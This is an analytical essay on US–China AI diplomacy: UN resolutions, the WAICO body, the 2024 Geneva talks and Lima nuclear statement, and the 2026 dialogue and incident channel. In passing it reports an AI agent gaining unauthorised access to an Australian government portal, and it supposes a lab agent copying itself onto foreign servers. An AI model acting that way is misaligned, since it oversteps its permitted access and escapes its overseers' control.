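American diplomats once argued for this kind of work. When the US representative introduced the March 2024 resolution, she told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Her delegation had consulted more than 120 countries on the text.

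The second Trump administration took the opposite view. In September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States did not attend the launch. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly would otherwise probably have appointed by consensus. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

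The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. CSIS gives another motive. In its AI Action Plan, the administration complains of growing Chinese influence in international bodies, and it would rather set standards by persuading other countries to buy American AI.

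The charge of regulation does not fit, because the Assembly created only a panel that may not prescribe policy and a meeting that ends in a summary. The administration may be more worried about what they could become, and both the instruction to agree on "common understandings" and China's conduct give that worry some basis. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, and CSIS believes that Beijing sees the UN as a way to blunt American leadership. But if Washington stays away, China will find it easier to gain influence there.

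In practice the American position has been less absolute. An adviser from the White House science office spoke at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, mainly about adoption and economic growth. In September, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that covered standards and investment, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The administration will accept joint statements that promote AI but rejects anything that looks like a step towards global rules, as Trump did again in Shenzhen in November 2026.

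Neither China nor the United States is using the UN to compare how they test frontier models. This is a serious practical obstacle to holding the exchange there, even if the UN were the better place in principle. China says it wants to work through the UN, but its delegates ask for capacity-building, while the United States wants to discuss testing with China directly.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

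On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, with a mission to promote cooperation and global governance on AI.

Reports differ on the size of the World AI Cooperation Organization's membership because governments kept signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts 29 founding members, the states that signed at the ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the same figure and adds eight countries that joined soon afterwards, making 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*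 (2026) reports that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July.

Ten of WAICO's 29 founding members are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the others include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Some participants in the Brookings discussion said that WAICO had few African members, which is misleading, but they were right that no Western power had joined. They also thought the founding was more about appearances than clear commitments, which is plausible, since WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

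In *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) describes WAICO as part of a wider Chinese effort to win over developing countries with free models and training. Xi Jinping has said the organisation will help align global rules and technical standards. A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers of partnership lead to dependency on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories by summer 2026.

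The United States and China cannot hold talks through WAICO, because the United States is not a member and shows no sign of wanting to join. But if WAICO develops testing standards for its members while US partners develop different ones, American and Chinese officials will need a way to compare the two sets, and the comparison will get harder the longer they wait.

### Few parties or many

Political scientists have studied the choice between small and large agreements for decades, mostly in trade and environmental policy. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) examined the belief that an agreement can be broad, with many members, or deep, with demanding duties, but rarely both. Reluctant states weaken the rules they help write. They argued that governments should start with a small group of committed states and admit others later. Newcomers then have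 to accept the founders' rules, and the agreement ends up deeper than one that began with everybody.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten states are negotiating rules for testing AI models before release. Strictness runs from 1 (a general promise to test) to 10 (compulsory tests with foreign observers). One state wants 1, the next wants 2, and so on up to 10. Each will accept weaker rules than it wants but not stricter ones. If all ten must consent to the same rule, they can agree only on 1. If the states that want 7 and 8 negotiate alone, they can agree on 7. The states that want 9 and 10 could then join at 7, while the state that wants 6 would have to accept a stricter rule than it wants or stay out.

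Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this result depends on every state having the same duty. If each state can take on a different duty, a reluctant member no longer holds back the others, and the trade-off disappears. In the illustration, the state that wants 8 promises 8, the state that wants 1 promises 1, and all ten can belong to the same agreement.

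The UN resolutions apply half of Gilligan's idea. They let each state follow its own approach, which helps explain why all 193 members could accept them. But a flexible agreement becomes deep only when its members make specific promises that others can check, and in 2024 the Assembly neither asked for such promises nor required states to write down their approaches.

The theory also supports US–China talks less than it first seems to. Two states can agree on 7 only because they want 7 and 8. If one wanted 2 and the other 9, they would agree on 2, and might have done better with other partners. The United States and China probably have closer aims on tests for dangerous biological knowledge than on rules for political speech. A small group has an advantage where its members' aims are close, so the two governments should choose topics where theirs are.

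Gilligan's solution does not address one problem with exchanging methods. States can take on different duties in the same agreement, but everyone in a meeting hears the same presentation, so officials will reveal only what they are willing to tell the listener they trust least. In US–China talks that listener is often the other side, so adding Britain or Singapore might not make the Americans much less candid. Adding every UN member would make both governments considerably less candid, because neither wants details of dangerous capabilities to reach states or armed groups that lack them. This favours a small meeting, though the right number of governments may well be five or ten rather than two.

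Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether the world needs one main institution for AI. They found that a central body would have more political weight and would save governments from paying for many overlapping ones. This matters most to poorer states, which cannot send experts to every meeting. But a central body might be slow to set up and adapt, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They also discuss forum shopping, where a government chooses whichever body suits it best. They concluded that a well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having many.

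They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended monitoring whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. Six years later, there are more such bodies. Chatham House notes that the UN panel counts over 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary. There are also clear examples of forum shopping. China promotes the UN and WAICO, where it has many supporters, while the United States prefers Pax Silica and direct talks.

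A US–China channel would add one more body to this list. It would be a small addition if the two governments limited it to work nobody else is doing, such as comparing unpublished test results. If they used it to write their own definitions of an AI incident while Costa Rica and others were writing different ones at the UN, they would worsen fragmentation.

### The states outside the room

The strongest moral argument against separate talks is that most people who will live with the results have no part in them. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Chatham House says other countries must often choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones, and have little influence over the standards for either. China itself made this argument at the Security Council in September 2025, when it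 warned against AI governance becoming a game for a "club of wealthy nations". This makes a private channel with Washington somewhat awkward for China to explain to its partners.

Excluding these countries also loses information. Testers who work in English and Chinese can miss failures that appear in Swahili or Bengali. Capelouto interviewed officials in Geneva who will have to deal with such failures. The head of Cameroon's IT agency is piloting a small model for civil servants, trained on the government's own data. In Tanzania, Nkundwe Mwasaga is developing a national system on which local start-ups can use either American or Chinese models. Both would benefit from knowing which tests those models had failed, and could report problems the developers never looked for.

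Defenders of separate talks can reply that comparing methods is different from making rules. If American and Chinese testers learn from each other how to detect a dangerous ability, Tanzania takes on no new obligation and its start-ups get safer models. A seat at the UN also does not guarantee influence. Capelouto notes that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries then adopted. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

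This reply is convincing for confidential testing work, but less so once the two governments start agreeing on standards. A test that the leading American and Chinese companies both use will soon be the normal test everywhere, even if no one calls it a rule. Other governments therefore have a good claim to help design such tests from the start, along with labels for AI-generated content and categories for reporting incidents. When the two powers have to develop methods in private, they could at least publish whatever would not help an attacker. The Dialogue in New York in May 2027 has a mandate to receive it.

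## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the statement on nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, between the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of that year, and never held a second round. Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, a subject that neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Assembly's resolutions had covered. Supporters of separate bilateral talks can cite that agreement, while sceptics can reply that the talks ended after one round, so it matters whether the talks led to the agreement.

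### An agreement to talk

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Their governments described the purpose differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks among areas for more dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs, and does not connect them with risk. It also reports Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's legitimate interests.

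The United States had said the talks would cover the dangers of AI, while China had described them only as talks about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. Officials met six months after the agreement.

### Advice on what to avoid

Before the talks, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass wrote for Brookings that the first problem was the word "AI", which in US–China meetings could mean anything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons. They wanted officials to choose a few specific topics. One was military AI, including how rigorously to test systems before deploying them. Another was technical standards for sharing sensitive data, so that researchers could work together on disease or climate without exposing personal information.

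Webster and Hass also advised China not to use the talks to try to reopen the export controls on advanced chips, because the Biden administration would not change them. They advised the United States not to use the talks to condemn Chinese surveillance, however justified the criticism. Otherwise the channel could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". For an early success, they suggested a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons.

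The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more tolerant of complaints. In *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (The Diplomat, April 2024), it predicted that both sides would raise these grievances and advised them to move on quickly. They could then build on the Bletchley Declaration by sharing standards and procedures for testing AI. CNAS considered this politically achievable because such tests mostly concern civilian products, which officials can discuss more candidly than weapons. It expected the delegations to find ways to share existing standards rather than write new ones. It also asked how either government could report a safety incident so that the other would believe it and act, a practical problem that the Bletchley signatories had not addressed.

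Under this plan, a separate track would help carry out a shared declaration. But the Bletchley Declaration mentions codes of conduct only for AI in general and does not mention armed forces, so CNAS read too much into it by crediting it with "military recommendations" such as codes of conduct. CNAS also suggested that the two navies start by agreeing what to do when a drone loses contact near both fleets. That proposal is sensible, but the two governments would have to negotiate it from scratch.

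### One day in Geneva

The American delegation's leaders were Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

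The White House had announced talks on AI risk and safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), also included global governance and an open-ended category, "other issues of respective concern".

Both governments used the talks to raise complaints. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Americans raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), records a "stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. Watson did not specify the misuse, but Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, note that China runs one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems. They also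 note that Beijing had earlier attacked the chip controls. China therefore raised one of the two complaints that Webster and Hass had warned against, and the United States may well have raised the other.

The two sides compared governance methods to some extent. Both readouts describe an exchange of views on managing risk, and according to the Chinese one, each side presented its governance measures. Neither government mentioned test procedures, results or named contacts. For future work, China wanted the UN to lead on global governance, while the United States spoke only of building a global consensus.

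*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a harsher account, citing four people who attended. They recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told its reporters that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He also thought they found extreme risks rather abstract because China was focused more on applying AI across its economy than on building general intelligence. Daniel Remler, a State Department official who took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in frontier AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. The named witnesses are all American, and a Chinese participant might have found the American remarks about misuse just as unhelpful.

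Singer blames a mismatch between the delegations: the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the chip controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, although they also describe the meeting as focused on military AI, which neither readout supports. The official lists of participants suggest the mismatch was only partial. China's internet regulator, which oversees the registration of AI models, attended and could have explained how registration works. But the diplomat leading China's delegation was responsible for relations with America, not AI.

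Hass thinks the main failure was poor preparation. In a 2026 Brookings podcast, he called the Geneva round "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. This is the most convincing explanation, because the two governments were still announcing different agendas the day before the meeting. It is also the easiest problem to fix, since diplomats can settle an agenda in advance even when they disagree about its contents.

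Sullivan (2026) concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, though both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Closed meetings are supposed to let officials discuss their methods candidly. Privacy alone was not enough to achieve that in Geneva, although a single day of talks was a limited test.

### One sentence in Lima

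In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, agreed in Beijing to hold a second round of talks, according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (2024). The second round had not taken place by 16 November, when Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima.

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This time the wording was the same in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The White House also reported a broader understanding that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese ministry left this out of its main readout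 but included it a few hours later in a separate summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

The nuclear sentence is narrower than many descriptions of it. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not mention AI, but *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* presents it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country can still use AI to detect incoming missiles, rank targets or recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would formally control the decision but rely heavily on the machine. The two governments did not define human control or arrange any way to check it. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic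 and wants the two countries to agree on detailed red lines instead.

MacCarthy and Schonander add that the Lima statement was not a formal agreement, because neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already preferred.

Even so, China had not joined the United States in this commitment before. Washington had made it in 2022, in a joint document with Britain and France, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

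Larger groups had failed to get China's agreement. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to join a text from Seoul opposing the use of AI in nuclear launches, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The text came from a conference on military AI, separate from the AI summit held there in May. Sullivan's essay offers part of an explanation, which is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and China would have to distance itself from Russia to accept it.

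Within a few months, China declined a nuclear commitment in a large forum and accepted one in a meeting with the United States alone. This is good but not conclusive evidence for separate bilateral talks. The Seoul text covered much else about military AI, so China may have had other objections, and Sullivan would not speculate when the reporter asked what had changed. The presidents also only had to make a promise, while comparing governance methods would require the two sides to explain how their tests work.

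### Geneva, the leaders or the unofficial talks

*China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva round with producing the nuclear statement. The Lima readouts give this some support, since both governments mentioned a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI. But both also mentioned sponsoring each other's UN resolutions, so they evidently saw the separate talks and the shared texts as parts of the same effort.

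The timing suggests that Geneva played a small part. Experts said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), before the Woodside summit, that nuclear command could be a point of agreement. According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations would have begun around the time of Woodside or earlier, well before Geneva. Camp and Bachman report that American officials had hoped to secure it as an early result of the Geneva talks, but they did not get it there. Sullivan then discussed AI safety with Xi in person in August.

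Unofficial experts had agreed on almost the same wording before the officials did. Since about 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an April 2024 Brookings paper by Hass and Colin Kahl, describes regular meetings in neutral countries that continued through the pandemic and two US administrations. The two teams had agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

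The teams also found a practical way to handle differences in vocabulary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than writing common ones, which would probably have been vague. An official could then see what the other side meant by a word without having to adopt its meaning. The same method would suit terms such as "incident" or "frontier model", because American and Chinese regulators need to know what the other side means by them before they can compare results.

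Track II experts can discuss such ideas while their governments deny responsibility for the outcome. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings team, points out that people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and need others to work through the options. He claims only that the dialogue contributes ideas. Nobody has shown that Chinese negotiators took the Lima sentence from it, and they could as easily have taken it from the 2022 American, British and French document.

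The presidents and their senior advisers therefore deserve most of the credit. Only they could commit their countries on nuclear weapons, and they handled the negotiation before and after Geneva. The Track II teams probably made the sentence easier to agree to by showing that Chinese security experts could accept it. Sullivan helped negotiate the statement and has an interest in it being seen as important, but this account of the timing fits the public record.

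Unofficial talks at that time were less suited to preparing an exchange of testing methods. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, of which only two dealt specifically with frontier AI safety. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few were engineers. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in another Track II meeting in May 2024, told DefenseScoop (2024) that autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command were serious enough to justify the effort. People with this background can draft a statement on nuclear launch decisions, but they would need colleagues with experience testing models to compare how two laboratories do it.

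### Why the channel ended

The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to staffing. It says generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council ran the American side, and no agency with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had a stake in continuing the talks. Turnover among senior US officials every four years makes the problem worse. The State Department post that Center had held also disappeared.

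A simpler explanation is that the new president wanted a different policy. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found that it favoured a far more laissez-faire approach and was not particularly interested. Within days of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and ordered a new policy centred on American dominance. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had already warned within a week of the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

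The evidence favours the change of policy. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, says the United States sent technical experts to Geneva. If they are right, generalists led the channel but did not staff it alone. The government's main team of model testers, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, also outlasted the transition. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and still evaluates models. But it could hardly have kept up a dialogue with Beijing against the president's wishes. The White House forced out a new head of CAISI after four days in April 2026, according to the Asia Society.

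Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, after Mythos, a powerful model from the US company Anthropic, had alarmed both governments. The Asia Society argues that even then neither country had an institution combining technical skill with political authority. If the lack of such an institution had been the main reason the first talks ended, it should also have prevented the two countries from agreeing to new ones.

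Staffing does help to explain why no second round took place in the eight months between the Geneva talks and Trump's inauguration, even though the Biden administration wanted to continue. Specialists whose permanent job was to compare methods might have kept exchanging documents while their superiors were busy with an election and a summit. But they would still have needed willing counterparts, and Sullivan recalls that China's leaders felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

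Moving the talks to a shared forum would not have protected them from the new policy either, since the same administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement. But the other governments in Paris could carry on without it, whereas the Geneva talks had no other participants to continue them.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons outlasted the Geneva channel, and in mid-2026 the Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The governments can keep it in force without holding meetings or paying staff, but an exchange of testing methods needs both because the models keep changing.

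## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, two years after the single round in Geneva. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By then their governments had agreed in writing on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If that happened, it would be the best argument for separate bilateral talks, because no declaration or UN body has produced such an exchange between the two countries.

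### Beijing in May

Bessent announced the talks before the two governments had settled what they were for. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to Malay Mail (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he counted the talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. Yet the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI, though it covers the new Board of Trade and Board of Investment and gives details on aircraft, beef and poultry.

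China made the formal announcement on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two sides also described different subjects. Bessent was worried about who might obtain the models, while Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in Malay Mail, thought the two countries could share best practices on managing AI's effects on society, such as youth employment. Officials would need labour economists for that exchange and engineers for one on testing models, so neither government could tell from the phrase "best practices" whom to send.

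Keeping models away from terrorists and criminals is a promising subject for the talks because neither government wants either group to have dangerous tools. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and Chinese companies release the strongest ones. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to leave open-source policy out of the talks. That would make the talks easier to hold, but it would exclude much of what Bessent's protocol would have to cover.

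### New York and Washington in September

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng returned to the subject in New York on 20 September and discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). They were meeting for the eighth round of their governments' trade consultations, to prepare for the Washington summit. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

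Public alarm about AI had grown by the time Xi reached Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of both companies then called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media described warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering to help the United States.

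Both governments softened their language before the summit. On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

The White House published its account late the next day. Hours earlier, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That remained true in one respect, because the two governments issued separate statements and no joint one. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

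| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
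| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Exchange of testing methods | No mention | No mention |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China kept its usual term, "AI", which Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses throughout. The two governments probably mean the same technology, since the Trump administration uses "SI" (super intelligence) for AI in general. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. An official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel doesn't cover accidents with ordinary chatbots. The two sides could prevent this misreading with a one-line definition.

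"Established" and "agreed on the establishment" leave some doubt about whether the dialogue already existed. But both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York meeting as the first. The difference between "by" and "in" November affects whether the two governments kept to their timetable.

China presented the AI items as part of an eight-point consensus that began with the overall relationship, according to Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". The two countries had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Neither passage on AI specifies which of the two lines officials should use if an incident involves a military AI system.

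### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models, and he wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He told his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

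The presidents met nine days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese readout. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump named "farm products, energy and super intelligence" as areas for closer cooperation. In the readout, each president uses his own government's term. The readout does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. It does mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, and that plan could include AI.

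Bessent described a more specific result after returning to Washington, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions.

Bessent's wording varied within the interview. He first said "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and then a "major military operation". A drone's choice of a single target is a military decision, but few officers would call it a major operation. A country could therefore let drones choose their own targets under the later wordings but not under the first. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used in Lima in 2024, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation without checking it is still involved.

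If China accepted any of these versions, it went beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with such an agreement but too general to confirm it. Both governments published the same sentence in Lima, but the only account of the agreement after Shenzhen was one official's recollection of a private conversation, so it does not yet count as a shared commitment.

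Trump gave a different account of the outcome. At the White House on 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency. The report gives no details of the rules, and the Chinese readout does not mention any rules.

### Did the November round take place?

The two governments needed the November round to settle what they had left open in September. Chinese officials close to the negotiations said that time had been very short and that they planned to take up specific problems in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

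There is no clear sign that this meeting happened. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, but a spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not answer (Wallstreetcn, 2026). On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, the business magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for November, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Bessent did not report an expert session in his interview after Shenzhen.

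Experts could have met without publicity, since confidentiality is one of the reasons for a separate track. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, which would satisfy the loose wording of both September texts. But two presidents with trade and Taiwan to discuss could not have compared test procedures in detail. If no experts met, the dialogue missed its first deadline. The Geneva talks ended after a similar lapse, when a planned second round did not take place.

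### What the three elements leave open

The dialogue is the least defined of the three elements. The governments have agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, but they have not published a list of risks, a schedule beyond November or the level of the officials who will attend. The word "next" implies a series of talks but does not commit the governments to one.

An exchange of best practices would be more useful, but the prospect of one rests on Bessent's statement that the United States "expects" it. He did not say whether officials would share documents, show each other tests or disclose results. Abiri, a legal scholar, proposes that the next stage of the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Officials would then discuss duties as well as methods. That would suit China, which already requires tests, better than the American administration, which relies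 mainly on voluntary ones.

The incident channel is the only element besides the dialogue that both governments have put in writing. Berkowitz reports that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone", but says it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the two sides still have to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, how quickly to report, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

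The Australian portal is a good test of these questions. The agent came from an American company and the victim was a third country, so Washington would have had no reason to tell Beijing under a narrow rule. It would have sent a report if the rule were broader, because a Chinese company's agent might behave the same way.

The choice between these rules depends on what the channel is for. In an emergency, each country needs a duty officer who can be reached at any hour, brief standard wording and an answer within minutes. The most valuable message may be that the government did not order whatever is happening, since a model acting on its own can look like a state attack. If the channel is for learning, engineers can spend weeks on a full report of what went wrong. Yuyuan Tantian wants both, with immediate notice of an escaped model and a growing collection of cases for studying how risks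 develop. The two governments would do better to separate the tasks, because a useful engineering report takes longer to write than a duty officer can wait.

Speed also depends on arrangements within each country. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou finds on a Saturday night that one of its agents has copied itself to servers in California. The laboratory has to tell a Chinese regulator, who has to decide that the problem is serious enough to report. A Chinese official then contacts an American one, who must find someone able to reach the company that runs the servers. The channel shortens only the step between the two officials, so it would achieve little if the laboratory waited until Monday to tell its own government.

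The two governments have not named the operators at either end of the line. They also have reasons not to use it, since a report reveals a weakness and may embarrass a leading company. Yuyuan Tantian proposes making reporting binding in some way, but that would be hard to enforce between two powers that have signed no treaty on AI. Regular contact might help more, because officials who exchange test messages and minor reports every month would at least know whom to call. Kelly and colleagues argue in the full title of their article that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

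### Expertise and authority

To exchange testing methods, governments need people who understand the tests and people who can decide how much to disclose. Paul Triolo writes in the Asia Society's roadmap for the dialogue that neither country has a single institution with enough of both expertise and authority.

On the American side, Bessent has led the talks and can take a question directly to the president, but the Treasury does not test AI models. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, tests them but has little political influence. The National Security Council and the State Department, which led the Geneva talks, know how to negotiate with China but would also have to borrow technical experts.

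China has a similar problem. He Lifeng has the rank to settle disputes between ministries, and the Commerce Ministry speaks for the trade consultations in which the AI dialogue began. The internet regulator, which oversees model registration and testing, has had no visible leading role in 2026. The foreign ministry led the Geneva talks, with the technical agencies in support, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry has probably lost that role, judging by Mao's response when she declined to give a date in October and referred the reporter to an unnamed "competent department".

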